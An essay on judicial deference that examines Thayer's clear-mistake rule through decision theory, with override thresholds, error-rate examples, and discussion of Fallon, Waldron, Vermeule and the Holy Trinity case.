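# Judicial deference under uncertainty: the decision-theoretic and institutional case for Thayer's clear-mistake rule

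## The choice a reviewing judge faces

Judicial review is a court's power to refuse to enforce a statute it finds unconstitutional. The United States Supreme Court asserted this power against an act of Congress in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and courts in many other countries now have a similar one. Judicial deference means letting the legislature's view of the constitution stand in at least some cases where the judge would have reached a different view. Lawyers have defended deference by appealing to democracy, tradition and the separation of powers. Another defence borrows from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Judges and legislatures both make mistakes, so a judge must decide how strong the case against a statute has to be before she refuses to enforce it.

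The best-known American rule of deference, called the clear-mistake rule or Thayerian deference, comes from James Bradley Thayer (1831–1902), who taught constitutional law and evidence at Harvard. In *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893), he held that a court may disregard a statute only when the legislature has made a mistake "so clear that it is not open to rational question". He also borrowed the standard of proof from criminal trials, saying that judges should strike down a statute only if they find it unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge who follows this rule will uphold some statutes that she thinks are probably invalid.

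Histories of the dispute over judicial power tend to begin with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state limit on bakers' working hours. Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, use Thayer's papers to trace his rule to the 1880s. In 1883 Thayer returned from England, which was about to extend the vote and whose courts could not annul an act of Parliament. Within months the Supreme Court struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, and in April 1884 Thayer published a first version of his argument in *The Nation*. He was mainly concerned with the power of Congress and was more willing to let courts overrule the states, though he wavered on this. Oliver Wendell Holmes, Felix Frankfurter and other admirers later brought the rule to the Supreme Court, which made a deferential test its default in the 1930s.

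### Two questions for the court

Thayer wrote that judges would hold an important but much simpler office if they only had to read the constitution and the statute and announce whether the two conflict. A court that finds a conflict must still answer what he called "the really momentous question", whether it can disregard the act. A judge therefore has to ask both whether the statute is unconstitutional and how sure a judge like her should be before acting on her answer. Her reading of the law settles the first question, but the second concerns her own reliability, the legislature's, and what happens when either gets it wrong.

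The override threshold is how likely a judge must think it is that a statute is unconstitutional before she strikes it down. A judge who thinks a statute is 70 percent likely to be unconstitutional would strike it down with a threshold of 50 percent and uphold it with a threshold of 95 percent, even though her reading of the constitution is the same in both cases. Thayer never attached a number to his standard.

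In *Thayerian Deference and Constitutional Interpretation*, Michael Smith (2025) concludes that deference is not a theory of interpretation, as originalism (the view that the constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted) and its rivals are. A judge needs such a theory before she can say whether a violation is clear. And because deference is a rule for courts, legislators and citizens must still work out for themselves what the constitution requires. Thayer himself called it a "rule of administration". On his account, a court that upholds a statute does not certify it as constitutional, just as a jury that acquits does not declare the defendant innocent.

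The clear-mistake rule resembles a jury's standard of proof, and Moyn and Stern trace it to the English law of evidence. They regard the borrowing as an error, because limiting a people's power to govern itself is very different from finding facts at a trial. Their objection has some force, since criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because people widely agree that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. There is no comparable agreement about which constitutional error is worse, so the high standard needs its own argument.

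Thayer also gave conflicting accounts of what the judge is uncertain about. In places he wrote as if the constitution leaves a range of answers open, so that "whatever choice is rational is constitutional". If so, a judge who upholds a debatable statute takes no risk, because the statute is valid. Elsewhere he supposed that a law might be unconstitutional under the correct reading of the constitution and that the court should still let it stand. Only this second account creates a problem of decision under uncertainty. The court may strike down a valid statute (a wrongful strike) or let an invalid one stand (a wrongful uphold), and any rule it adopts will sometimes lead to one of these errors.

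### Reasons for not acting on one's own view

A judge may have a second-order reason not to act on her best reading of the law. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, follows Joseph Raz in using the term for reasons about other reasons. Raz's example was an investor, tired at the end of a long day, who must accept or refuse an offer that evening. She refuses because she thinks she is in no state to judge the offer, not because she has found it to be bad. In law, a second-order reason is a reason to decide by a rule, or to leave the decision to someone else, instead of weighing the merits oneself.

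The legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a defence of Thayer's rule on this idea in *Second-Order Perfectionism* (2007). Perfectionism here is the view, associated above all with Ronald Dworkin, that judges should read the constitution in whatever way puts it in the best moral light, within the limits that text and precedent allow. A first-order perfectionist tries to do this directly, case by case. A second-order perfectionist has the same aim but asks which way of judging will come closest to achieving it, given the judges there actually are. If their moral judgement is poor and legislatures reason tolerably well, a court that always tries to find the best reading will produce a worse constitution than a court that defers, so a perfectionist ought to prefer Thayer's rule.

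This defence can concede to Thayer's opponents that there may be right answers about constitutional rights, and that the judge's view may be the best she can manage. But a perfectionist defers only because judges are unreliable, and would have no reason to defer if they turned out to be reliable.

The same reasoning applies to statutes. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, gave the example of a ban on drawing blood in the streets. Read literally, it would punish a surgeon who treated a collapsed passer-by by bleeding him, and Blackstone thought the ban should not cover such treatment. Siegel (2007) reports in *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible* that the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks one can agree that absurd results are bad and still deny courts a general power to correct them. Judges with this power will sometimes call a result absurd when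 they have only misunderstood the statute's purpose. They will also spend time looking for absurdities, and people planning their affairs will have to guess what a court might find absurd.

### What theories of democracy and interpretation leave open

Someone who defends deference in this way needs an account of how judges and legislators perform. Sunstein and Vermeule (2003) argued in *Interpretation and Institutions* that most writing about legal interpretation tries to do without one. They imagine a decades-old statute that bans any food colouring that "causes cancer". New instruments can now detect carcinogens so weak that they are about as dangerous as eating two peanuts with the permitted traces of mould toxin. A company asks a court to exempt its additive. Appeals to democracy do not resolve the case, because a judge can claim to respect the legislature's words by applying the ban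 literally, or its purpose of making food safer by granting the exemption.

Two kinds of fact would help. The first is institutional capacity, which is how well a given body can in practice gather information, reason and decide on a given kind of question. Here, that means whether judges working from briefs and expert testimony can tell a negligible risk from a serious one. The second is systemic effects, which are how a way of judging affects legislatures, other judges, litigants and people planning their affairs. Here, they include whether the legislature would amend the ban if courts enforced it to the letter, and how many manufacturers would go to court to seek an exception if courts made them. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that large claims about democracy, legitimacy or the nature of interpretation can seldom rule out any reasonable approach without such facts.

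The thesis also applies to the threshold for striking down statutes. A commitment to democracy does not by itself favour the elected branch, because there is a democratic argument for the courts too. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 78 that the people are the principal, and that they appoint legislators as agents on the terms the constitution lays down and judges as further agents to hold the legislators to those terms. Vermeule (2002), in *Judicial Review and Institutional Choice*, accepts that this argument would be persuasive if judges were infallible and perfectly faithful. Since they are neither, the choice depends on how their incompetence and self-interest compare with the legislature's, which the ideal of democracy does not settle.

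Theories of interpretation don't settle how much judges should defer either. An originalist counts a ruling as mistaken if it departs from the original meaning, while a follower of Dworkin counts it as mistaken if it misses the best moral reading. Both standards define a mistake, but neither shows how often judges would make one, or whether legislators would do so more often. Originalists who agree on every disputed clause could still disagree about the threshold for deference if one trusted judges with historical evidence and another did not.

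Some reasons to restrain courts do not depend on error rates. Jeremy Waldron, a prominent critic of judicial review, holds that citizens who disagree about rights are entitled to settle the matter by equal votes, and that overruling them wrongs them even when the judges are correct. Vermeule replies to arguments of this type that such commitments are usually too abstract to choose between real institutions. This reply works well against those who value democracy for what it produces, but it is less effective against Waldron, whose principle does favour legislatures over courts. Still, unless that principle outweighs everything else, someone who holds it must say how many wrongful upholds she would accept for its sake, and she needs facts about error rates to do so.

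### Four rules and one statute

The debate is over which rule courts should follow when reviewing statutes. Under full review, a court strikes down a statute whenever it thinks the statute is more likely than not unconstitutional. Under the clear-mistake rule, it does so only when the statute is unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt. With no review, the legislature is the final judge of its own powers, as in the British system that Thayer admired. The constitution still binds legislators, but no court enforces it against them.

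The remaining rule comes from Vermeule (2006), who proposed in *Judging Under Uncertainty* that judges defer to legislatures wherever constitutional language is unclear or states a general aspiration. His main reason was that nobody knows whether more ambitious judging does any good, while its drawbacks are plain. Under this clear-text rule, courts would still enforce clear and specific provisions. But Siegel notes that, by Vermeule's own account, they would stop enforcing the Bill of Rights and the Fourteenth Amendment, and would leave free speech, due process and equal protection to legislatures.

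The clear-text rule is a different kind of rule from Thayer's, though it is easily mistaken for a stricter version of it. A hypothetical statute shows the difference. Suppose Congress, worried about bank runs, makes it a crime to publish any statement, even a true one, that a bank is insolvent while federal examiners are inspecting it. The penalty is up to thirty days in jail, and a magistrate tries the case without a jury. A convicted journalist challenges the statute on two grounds.

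One is the freedom of speech, which the First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge but does not define. If the judge is 75 percent sure that the ban on true statements violates the amendment, she strikes it down under full review and upholds it under Thayer's rule. If further study makes her 99 percent sure, and she can no longer see how a reasonable legislator could disagree, she can strike it down under Thayer's rule too. Under the clear-text rule she upholds the ban however sure she is, because "the freedom of speech" is a general phrase and Congress decides how to apply it.

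The journalist also objects to the lack of a jury. Article III of the Constitution provides that the trial of "all Crimes, except in Cases of Impeachment, shall be by Jury", but courts have long excepted petty offences, relying on older English and colonial practice. Suppose the judge is 75 percent sure that this exception is a mistake, but cannot call the historical case for it unreasonable. She would uphold the provision under Thayer's rule, but strike it down under the clear-text rule if she applied it strictly, reading the words without the history.

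| Rule | Speech claim, judge 75% sure | Speech claim, judge 99% sure | Jury claim, judge 75% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Strike down | Strike down | Strike down |
| Clear-mistake rule | Uphold | Strike down | Uphold |
| Clear-text rule | Uphold | Uphold | Strike down |
| No review | Statute stands | Statute stands | Statute stands |

One could dispute the last column by arguing that "crimes" is itself ambiguous, in which case Vermeule's judge would uphold too. But her decision would still depend on how she classifies the text, not on how confident she is in her overall conclusion.

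Full review, Thayer's clear-mistake rule and no review differ only in how confident a judge must be that a statute is unconstitutional before she overrides it. Full review requires confidence just above one half, the clear-mistake rule requires near certainty, and under no review no level of confidence is enough. Vermeule's clear-text rule has no such threshold. A judge who follows it can stop as soon as she sees that the constitutional provision is a general one, whereas a judge who follows Thayer must complete the whole constitutional inquiry before she knows whether to defer, and must then gauge her own certainty correctly. Evidence that judges are overconfident therefore weakens the case for Thayer's rule more than the case for Vermeule's. Evidence that the worst statutes tend to violate open-ended clauses, such as equal protection, weakens the case for Vermeule's rule more.

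### Thayer's own defence

Thayer offered little help in choosing among these rules. Sunstein (2024), in *Thayerism*, calls Thayer's defence of the clear-mistake rule "very thin" because, for the most part, it claimed to describe what American courts had always done and did not try to justify the practice. According to Webb (2024), in *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint*, none of Thayer's later followers systematically checked that description. Law & Liberty's *The Common Law Roots of the Duty of Clarity* finds substantial support for a duty of clarity in the legal thought of the founding period. It adds that this thought is also consistent with a searching inquiry into what the constitution means, which would protect a statute less than a rule that upholds it on any possible reading.

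"Very thin" is a little hard on Thayer. He pointed out that a legislature must form a view of its powers before it can act, and that its view is often the only one anyone takes, because many statutes never come before a court. He also thought that people should look to their legislators for protection against bad laws and hold them responsible. Moyn and Stern find behind this a theory of "educative democracy", in which a mass electorate will err but will learn from its errors better than any governing elite. These are reasons to give the legislature's judgement some weight, but they do not show how much. A judge could accept all of them and still set her threshold at 60 percent.

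Sunstein says the clear-mistake rule either makes a great deal of sense or is "preposterous", depending on one's beliefs about how judges, legislators and others are likely to perform. He adds that it may work only as a pact in which judges of each political camp defer so long as the other camp does. Mixed beliefs would support selective deference, of the kind that the constitutional scholars Alexander Bickel and John Hart Ely defended. Ely wanted courts to leave most policy alone but to step in when those in power rig the political process against their rivals. A judge who agrees with Ely would defer to Congress on a tax but examine a law that changes voting rules much more closely.

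## Setting the threshold when the error rates and costs are known

Ely's judge defers on taxes and scrutinizes voting laws closely, so she has a different override threshold for each. If she knew how often she makes mistakes and how much harm each kind does, she could calculate what the thresholds should be. No judge knows this exactly, but the calculation still shows which facts and values a defender of the clear-mistake rule has to supply.

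### From two losses to a threshold

Let p be the probability, given everything the judge knows, that a statute is unconstitutional. Let S be the loss from wrongly striking it down and U the loss from wrongly upholding it. Striking down a statute may also cause a loss when the judge is right, such as disruption to people who have relied on it. Call this extra loss C.

If the judge strikes the statute down, there is a probability of 1 − p that it was valid, so her expected loss is (1 − p)S + C. If she upholds it, her expected loss is pU. Striking is the better choice when

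(1 − p)S + C < pU

which rearranges to

p > (S + C) / (S + U)

The right-hand side is the override threshold. Suppose C is zero. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is full review. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful uphold, the threshold is 90 percent. Conversely, a judge who insists on 95 percent certainty must think a wrongful strike nineteen times as bad as a wrongful uphold, and one who insists on 99 percent must think it ninety-nine times as bad.

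An extra cost C of striking down a law raises the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad and C is a fifth as large as either, the threshold rises from 50 to 60 percent. If C is as large as U, the judge should never strike down a law, because even a correct ruling would do as much harm as it prevents.

In the hypothetical case of the journalist who published a true report about an insolvent bank, one judge was 75 percent sure that the ban violated the freedom of speech. With C at zero, she should strike it down unless she thinks a wrongful strike is at least three times as bad as a wrongful uphold. Under Thayer's rule, she would uphold the ban, so a defender of the rule has to explain why a wrongful strike is that much worse.

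### How accurate the judge has to be

The p in the formula is not the judge's feeling of confidence. It depends on how often she is right, and on how common invalid statutes are in the first place. Let π be the share of the statutes before her that are invalid. Let r be the fraction of invalid statutes that she correctly finds invalid, and w the fraction of valid statutes that she wrongly finds invalid. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the odds that a statute she has found invalid really is:

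p / (1 − p) = (r / w) × π / (1 − π)

Suppose one statute in ten is invalid and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of valid statutes and 80 percent of invalid ones. Then r/w is 4 and the odds are 4 to 9, so p is about 31 percent. Most of the statutes she finds invalid are in fact valid, because she sees nine valid statutes for every invalid one.

The economist Ronald Heiner put a condition of this kind at the centre of a theory of why people follow rules. According to Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), people who cannot reliably tell which situation they are in do better by giving up some of their options. They should keep an action available only if the expected gain from taking it when it is right exceeds the expected loss from taking it when it is wrong. If g is the gain and l the loss, this means that gπr must exceed l(1 − π)w. Araki (1990), in *Reliability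 of Decision Making*, follows Heiner's later papers and writes the reliability condition as

r / w > (l / g) × (1 − π) / π

For a reviewing judge, the action is striking down a statute. When C is zero, g = U and l = S, and the condition is the threshold formula combined with Bayes' rule. When C is positive, g = U − C and l = S + C.

Heiner called the right-hand side the tolerance limit. It rises steeply as the situations that call for an action become rarer, so a fallible person should sometimes give up an action altogether even though it would occasionally help. Likewise, quite accurate judges can do more harm than good if the legislature seldom passes an invalid statute, because nearly every statute they strike down will be valid.

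Better evidence helps a judge only as far as she can use it. Araki sets out Heiner's formula for combining the reliability of a message with the reliability of the person who reads it. Suppose that the arguments in a case point towards invalidity for 90 percent of invalid statutes and 10 percent of valid ones, a ratio of 9. If the judge reads such arguments correctly 80 percent of the time, a ratio of 4, the combined ratio is only about 2.8. Heiner added that more informative messages tend to be more complicated and harder to read, so beyond some point more information makes decisions worse. A judge with a huge historical record may be less reliable than one with a short summary.

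### A thousand statutes

The following invented figures show how the rules compare. Of 1,000 statutes, 100 are invalid. Under full review, a court strikes down 80 of the invalid statutes and 180 valid ones. Under the clear-mistake rule, it strikes down 40 invalid statutes and 18 valid ones. With no review, all 100 invalid statutes stand. The last three columns of the table give the total loss for different values of U/S, with each wrongful strike counted as one unit and C set at zero.

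| Rule | Wrongful upholds | Wrongful strikes | Loss if U/S = 0.25 | Loss if U/S = 1 | Loss if U/S = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 900 |
| Clear-mistake rule | 60 | 18 | 33 | 78 | 558 |
| Full review | 20 | 180 | 185 | 200 | 360 |

No review is best when U/S is below 0.45, the clear-mistake rule when it is between 0.45 and 4.05, and full review when it is above 4.05. Compared with no review, the clear-mistake rule prevents 40 wrongful upholds but adds 18 wrongful strikes, which is worthwhile if U/S is above 18/40, or 0.45. Moving from the clear-mistake rule to full review prevents another 40 wrongful upholds but adds another 162 wrongful strikes, which is worthwhile only if U/S is above 162/40, or 4.05.

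Heiner's condition compares having a power only with not having it. Full review meets that condition once U/S exceeds 2.25, but between 2.25 and 4.05 the clear-mistake rule does better than full review. A court may therefore be accurate enough to deserve some power of review but not accurate enough to use it whenever it thinks a statute is probably invalid.

When the two errors are equally bad, full review has the highest loss in the table, even though choosing it seems to follow from the threshold formula. This is because the judges in the example are overconfident. Of the 260 statutes they think are more likely than not invalid, only 80 (31 percent) are. Of the statutes they call invalid beyond reasonable doubt, 69 percent are. If their confidence matched their accuracy, full review would be the best rule at U/S = 1. A clear-mistake rule can therefore make sense even to someone who does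 not think wrongful strikes are the worse error, because it corrects for judges' overconfidence.

The same overconfidence creates a difficulty for Thayer's followers. A 90 percent threshold implies that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful uphold, which makes U/S about 0.11. Someone who believes this should prefer no review at all in the example, because 69 percent accuracy is not enough to justify even the strikes the judges are surest about.

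The results also depend on how often the legislature passes invalid statutes. If only 20 of the 1,000 statutes were invalid and the judges were equally accurate, the clear-mistake rule would catch 8 of them and wrongly strike down about 20 valid ones. It would then beat no review only if U/S were above 2.45, compared with 0.45 in the original example. A small extra cost of striking, C, has a similar but weaker effect. If C is a fifth of S, the two dividing lines in the original example rise from 0.45 and 4.05 to about 0.74 and 5.06.

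### Doubt about one's own accuracy

It is tempting to say that a judge who is unsure how accurate she is should raise her threshold for that reason alone. For a fixed rule this is a mistake. With C at zero, the expected loss per statute is

π(1 − r)U + (1 − π)wS

Here r and w each appear only once, multiplied by fixed amounts. If the judge is unsure what her r and w are, she can put in their averages and get the same answer as if she knew them exactly. (A positive C does not change this.)

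Judges applying the clear-mistake rule might be better or worse than in the example. Suppose they are equally likely to catch 60 invalid statutes and wrongly strike down 8 valid ones, or to catch 20 and wrongly strike down 28. If both errors are equally bad, the loss is 48 in the first case and 108 in the second. The average is 78, the same as before and still lower than the loss of 100 under no review.

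In a single case, the judge's doubts should already have lowered p. If she thinks she may have misread the history of the First Amendment, she should be less than 75 percent sure that the ban on true statements is invalid. If she also raises her threshold for that reason, she counts the same doubt twice.

Doubt does matter if it lowers a judge's estimate of her average accuracy. If she learns that people in her position usually overrate themselves, she should expect to catch fewer invalid statutes, or to strike down more valid ones, than she had assumed. A judge who cannot estimate her average accuracy cannot use this method and needs another.

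Doubt also matters to a risk-averse person, who would accept a somewhat worse average to avoid the worst outcomes. With the uncertain judges just described, the clear-mistake rule might produce a loss of 108, while no review produces a certain loss of 100. A sufficiently cautious person would choose no review.

But caution can also be a reason for judicial review. Suppose the judges' accuracy is known and the legislature's is not, so that the number of invalid statutes is equally likely to be 20 or 180. The loss is then either 20 or 180 under no review, but about 32 or 124 under the clear-mistake rule, so the cautious choice is to have some review. Epstein (1985) makes this type of argument, without numbers, in *Judicial Review*. He reads the American constitution as reflecting a strong aversion to the risks of politics, and compares its division of power among several institutions to an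 investor's diversification. Aversion to risk therefore supports deference only if courts are the greater source of danger.

### Which error is worse

Epstein was replying to Antonin Scalia, then a federal appeals judge, who had argued that courts should not protect economic liberties because they would do it badly. Epstein agreed that judges had made many mistakes in this area. But he objected that Scalia considered only the danger of intervening when the constitution does not justify it, which Epstein called type I error, and ignored the danger of failing to intervene when it does (type II error). Epstein wanted to minimise the total harm from greedy legislatures and incompetent courts. Clark Neily, a lawyer quoted in First Things' *Is Judicial Abdication a Bigger Problem Than Judicial Activism?*, similarly describes the dispute over judicial restraint as largely about which way courts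 should err.

Epstein said that courts should reduce both errors. More skilful judges could do that, but changing the threshold cannot. In the example above, moving from the clear-mistake rule to full review prevents 40 wrongful upholds but adds 162 wrongful strikes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, so some weighting is unavoidable.

In *Symmetry's Mandate*, Walters defends giving equal weight to both kinds of error in administrative law, where an agency can regulate more than a statute allows or less than it requires. He finds no value-neutral reason to think one more excusable than the other. Constitutional errors may well be different, since many constitutional provisions exist specifically to prevent certain acts of government. But Walters's argument suggests that anyone who wants a threshold far from 50 percent will need to defend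 it on moral grounds.

In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) argues on moral grounds that wrongly upholding a law should weigh more than wrongly striking one down. If violating a fundamental right is worse than protecting it too much, there is reason to let both courts and legislatures block a law, even if neither is more accurate. Fallon is responding to Waldron, who argued that in a society whose legislators take rights seriously, courts are no more likely than legislatures to decide questions of rights correctly, and that good outcomes therefore give no reason for judicial review. Fallon accepts the premise for the sake of argument but rejects the inference.

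Fallon's main analogy is the criminal jury. In a federal trial, all twelve jurors must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt before they can convict. A majority vote with a lower standard of proof would produce fewer mistakes in total, but the legal system accepts more mistakes so that fewer innocent people are convicted. Fallon sees the same preference in the rule that a federal bill must pass both houses of Congress and survive any presidential veto.

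The threshold formula reproduces Waldron's argument. Suppose a judge initially thinks a statute is equally likely to be valid or invalid. The legislature indicated that it is valid by passing it, but she reads it as invalid. If she thinks the two views are equally reliable and independent, they cancel out and p is 50 percent. She should then strike the statute down if U is greater than S + 2C. Waldron's premise of equal accuracy therefore favours the legislature only if wrongly upholding a statute is not much worse than wrongly striking one down.

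Thayer and Fallon both borrow from the criminal trial, but Thayer gives the benefit of the doubt to the statute, while Fallon gives it to the person whose rights the statute may violate. With C at zero, the threshold is 90 percent if a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful uphold, and 10 percent if the reverse is true. Fallon says most people would rather free three, five or perhaps nine guilty defendants than convict an innocent one, but he gives no such ratio for constitutional errors and admits he has no formula for finding one.

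He does reject extreme ratios. Frank Cross, who had made a similar case for multiple vetoes, thought that even a "wildly incompetent" court would be a useful backstop against unconstitutional laws. In the 1,000-statute example, a court that decided by tossing a coin would strike down 50 invalid statutes and 450 valid ones, which is better than no review if U/S is above 9. But at that ratio, striking down all 1,000 statutes would be better still. Cross's argument therefore works only for someone who would rather have no legislation than what the legislature actually passes.

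Fallon asks why a society that likes vetoes should stop at two or three, and answers that an additional veto is most useful when the institution holding it notices things the others miss. Courts see how a statute affects particular people, including people whose situation the legislature never foresaw, and legal training makes judges attentive to rights as earlier generations understood them. This difference in perspective is important because every statute a court reviews has already passed the legislature, so a court that saw only what legislators saw would catch few of the mistakes they had missed.

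The weights may also change what people do. In criminal law, Daniel Epps argues that rules favouring defendants increase crime, and that society responds with longer sentences and broader criminal statutes. Bronsteen and Masur reply in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle* (2015) that longer sentences may themselves reduce crime, and that the same rules spare some innocent people from being charged, so the overall effect is uncertain. The 1,000-statute example leaves out such effects because it assumes that the legislature passes the same statutes whatever the court does.

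### How long a mistake lasts

A juror's veto is much less final than the Supreme Court's, which weakens the jury analogy. Fallon notes that when a single juror refuses to convict, the prosecution can try the defendant again, and he cites a study in which this happened in 34 percent of cases with a hung jury. When the Court rules a statute unconstitutional, reversing the ruling takes a constitutional amendment unless the Court changes its mind. An amendment normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If the Court wrongly upholds a statute, a legislature can still repeal it by ordinary legislation.

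This is a reason to make S larger. As a rough illustration, suppose the two errors do equal harm each year, a wrongful strike lasts thirty years on average, and Congress would repeal an invalid statute after ten. A wrongful strike then does three times as much total harm, and the threshold with C at zero is 75 percent. For the difference in duration alone to raise the threshold to 90 percent, wrongful strikes would have to last nine times as long as wrongful upholds.

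The gap may be smaller than the rules for amendment suggest. Repealing a statute is difficult because the repeal must also get through both houses and past the President, especially if the people the statute harms are few or unpopular. Repeal also comes too late for someone who has already served a prison sentence. A ruling against one statute often leaves Congress free to pass another with much the same aim. If the Court wrongly struck down the ban on true reports about banks, Congress could still punish false ones, and the only loss would be the extra protection against bank runs that the broader ban would have given.

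Some legal systems make rulings easier to reverse. Fallon considers those in which a legislature can override a court's decision by an ordinary majority. Wrongly striking down a statute would then do less harm, so the court could adopt a lower threshold. Waldron doubts that overriding would be as easy in practice as on paper, because a court's decision has a standing in the political culture that makes it hard to oppose. Fallon adds that if courts struck down statutes only for clear mistakes, there would be a better case for making their rulings hard to override. On this view, the difficulty of amending the American constitution is a reason for American judges to defer more than judges elsewhere, but how much more depends on how often legislatures actually correct their own mistakes.

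### When striking down a law violates rights

So far, wrongly striking down a law has meant losing a useful one, but it can also mean losing one that protected someone's rights. Fallon's own example is *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied Congress the power to keep slavery out of the territories. In such a case, overprotecting one person's claimed right also underprotects another's, so the reason for thinking overprotection the less serious error no longer applies.

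Fallon therefore has to assume that legislative action is more likely than inaction to violate fundamental rights. Tushnet (2010), in *How Different are Waldron's and Fallon's Core Cases*, calls this a "libertarian presupposition" and treats it as central to Fallon's case. The label is fair, because a legislature that does nothing leaves people exposed to violence, discrimination or exploitation by others, and someone who counts these as violations of rights will not agree that inaction is safer.

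Fallon discusses evidence on this assumption from Ran Hirschl, who studied the introduction of bills of rights and judicial review in Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa. Hirschl found that the courts had strengthened privacy, free expression and formal equality but had done little to distribute wealth more fairly, and had sometimes protected the economy from attempts to reduce inequality. Fallon replies that economic regulation does not usually threaten fundamental rights, so a court need not strike it down. Epstein, by contrast, thinks courts do great harm by failing to protect property and contracts, because investors who fear that the government may take their assets will choose only projects that pay back quickly. He therefore wants courts to review economic laws more strictly. Fallon leaves open how strict review should be, but says that deference is probably more attractive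 on his argument than on the usual one, which assumes that courts are more accurate than legislatures.

Waldron's claim that overruling citizens wrongs them also affects the weights, since on his view every wrongful strike violates rights. If self-government is as important as free speech or religious liberty, there is no reason to err on the side of the rights that courts usually protect. Fallon thinks certain individual rights matter more, and that most people agree, but he does not attempt a full defence, which he says would take a very long argument. Much of the disagreement over the threshold is about how to weigh self-government against these rights, so two people could accept the same figures for the accuracy of courts and still set very different thresholds.

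Because of these difficulties, Fallon's argument does not produce one threshold for all cases. It is strongest where a statute threatens a fundamental right and protects none. He says judicial review of disputes about federalism or the separation of powers would need some other justification. His argument also doesn't support a second veto where fundamental rights conflict, as when a law against hate speech protects minorities by restricting speakers. He tentatively suggests that courts should first ask whether a case could reasonably be seen as a conflict of this kind. If so, they should either leave it to the legislature or allow the legislature to override their decision.

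That suggestion depends on his concession that courts are no more accurate than legislatures. If wrongly striking down a statute is as bad as wrongly upholding one, and the two institutions are equally reliable, a judge who disagrees with the legislature is left with a 50 percent chance that the statute is invalid. Any additional harm from striking it down is then enough to make her uphold it. If courts were clearly better than legislatures at settling conflicts between rights, they would have reason to decide these cases too.

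## Estimating how reliable courts and legislatures are

Fallon granted only for the sake of argument that courts and legislatures are equally accurate. To set a threshold in practice, someone has to estimate how often each is wrong.

The legal scholar Neil Komesar proposed approaching such estimates through comparative institutional analysis. He argues that every legal decision is partly a decision about who should decide, and that all the candidates are imperfect. A flaw in one institution is a reason to move a question to another only if the other would handle it better. Legislators may give in to a lobby, for example, but a court that took over might know too little about the industry to do better. Likewise, a court's mistake does not show that Congress should have made the final decision.

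The example of 1,000 statutes shows why the comparison is necessary. There, full review was better than no review if a wrongful uphold was more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful strike. That threshold rises to 5 if the court is much less accurate, catching only 60 of the 100 invalid statutes and wrongly striking down 300 valid ones. But if the legislature is also worse, and 300 of the 1,000 statutes are invalid, a court with the same error rates catches 180 of them and wrongly strikes down about 233 valid statutes. The threshold then falls to about 1.3, so full review is easier to justify than in the original example, even though the court is less accurate.

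In *Interpretive Theory in Its Infancy* (2003), Sunstein and Vermeule complain that legal theorists tend to idealize courts while viewing legislatures realistically. Vermeule has tried to correct this idealized view of courts with evidence of how judges go wrong.

### How the Supreme Court read the record in *Holy Trinity*

His main case study is *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). An 1885 act banned bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". It exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not ministers. In 1887 a New York church hired E. Walpole Warren, who lived in England, as its rector, and the government sued the church.

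The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the church. Justice David Brewer admitted that the contract fell within the letter of the act, but he held that Congress had meant to keep out only cheap manual labour. He observed that nobody had complained of "a surplus of brain toilers" (extracts reprinted by OUP, 2013). He relied in particular on a report by a Senate committee, which had noticed that a court might apply the bill to professional work. The committee wrote that it left the wording alone because it expected courts to read it as covering only manual work, and because it wanted the bill passed before Congress adjourned.

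Vermeule traced the bill's history after that report. As Blatt (2009) recounts in *Missing the Mark*, the bill's floor manager offered several amendments without success, including an exemption for intellectual services, and the Senate adjourned without passing the bill. The bill came back in the next session with other amendments but without the exemption, although there was now plenty of time to add it. In debate, the manager apparently agreed that the bill covered intellectual work. Brewer therefore based his account of Congress's intent on a statement that later events contradicted.

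According to Siegel, Vermeule argues that judges may do better to ignore legislative history even if they think that the legislature's intention is what matters and that the history is good evidence of it. Legislative history is long and varied, courts have little time for it, and a judge who misreads it can end up further from the legislature's intention than if she had simply applied the text. This is an example of Heiner's point that informative messages may be too hard for the reader to use.

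A single famous case cannot show how often courts make such mistakes, and the Court may have reached the right result in this one. The lower court's ruling against the church prompted Congress to amend the act in March 1891, before the Supreme Court heard the case, to exempt "ministers of any religious denomination". Blatt takes the amendment as evidence that Congress never meant to cover ministers, which would make Brewer's result right and his reasons wrong. Neither Brewer nor Antonin Scalia, who became the decision's most prominent critic, mentioned the amendment, and other scholars have mentioned it only in passing. If Blatt is correct, a list of badly reasoned opinions will overstate how often courts reach bad results. The scholars who would compile that list may also be unreliable, since they had far more time than Brewer did and still gave little attention to the most relevant text.

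The episode is also evidence about Congress's reliability. Legislators passed a ban broad enough to cover a clergyman, although a committee had noticed the broad wording beforehand. Congress corrected the mistake before the Supreme Court ruled. A defender of deference can cite the correction, but it came about three years after the government sued the church.

### Insulation from politics

Federal judges in the United States hold office during good behaviour, normally for life, so they can rule against a popular statute without losing their jobs. Many people see this independence as a reason to trust judges with the constitution. Vermeule replies that independent judges can resist the public when it is mistaken, but can also persist in mistakes that the public would have corrected.

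Insulation can also deprive judges of information. Vermeule argues that executive agencies, which deal with politicians all the time, are closer to the legislative process and understand the purposes of statutes better than judges do. And legislators who care only about re-election will still respect the constitution if their voters insist on it.

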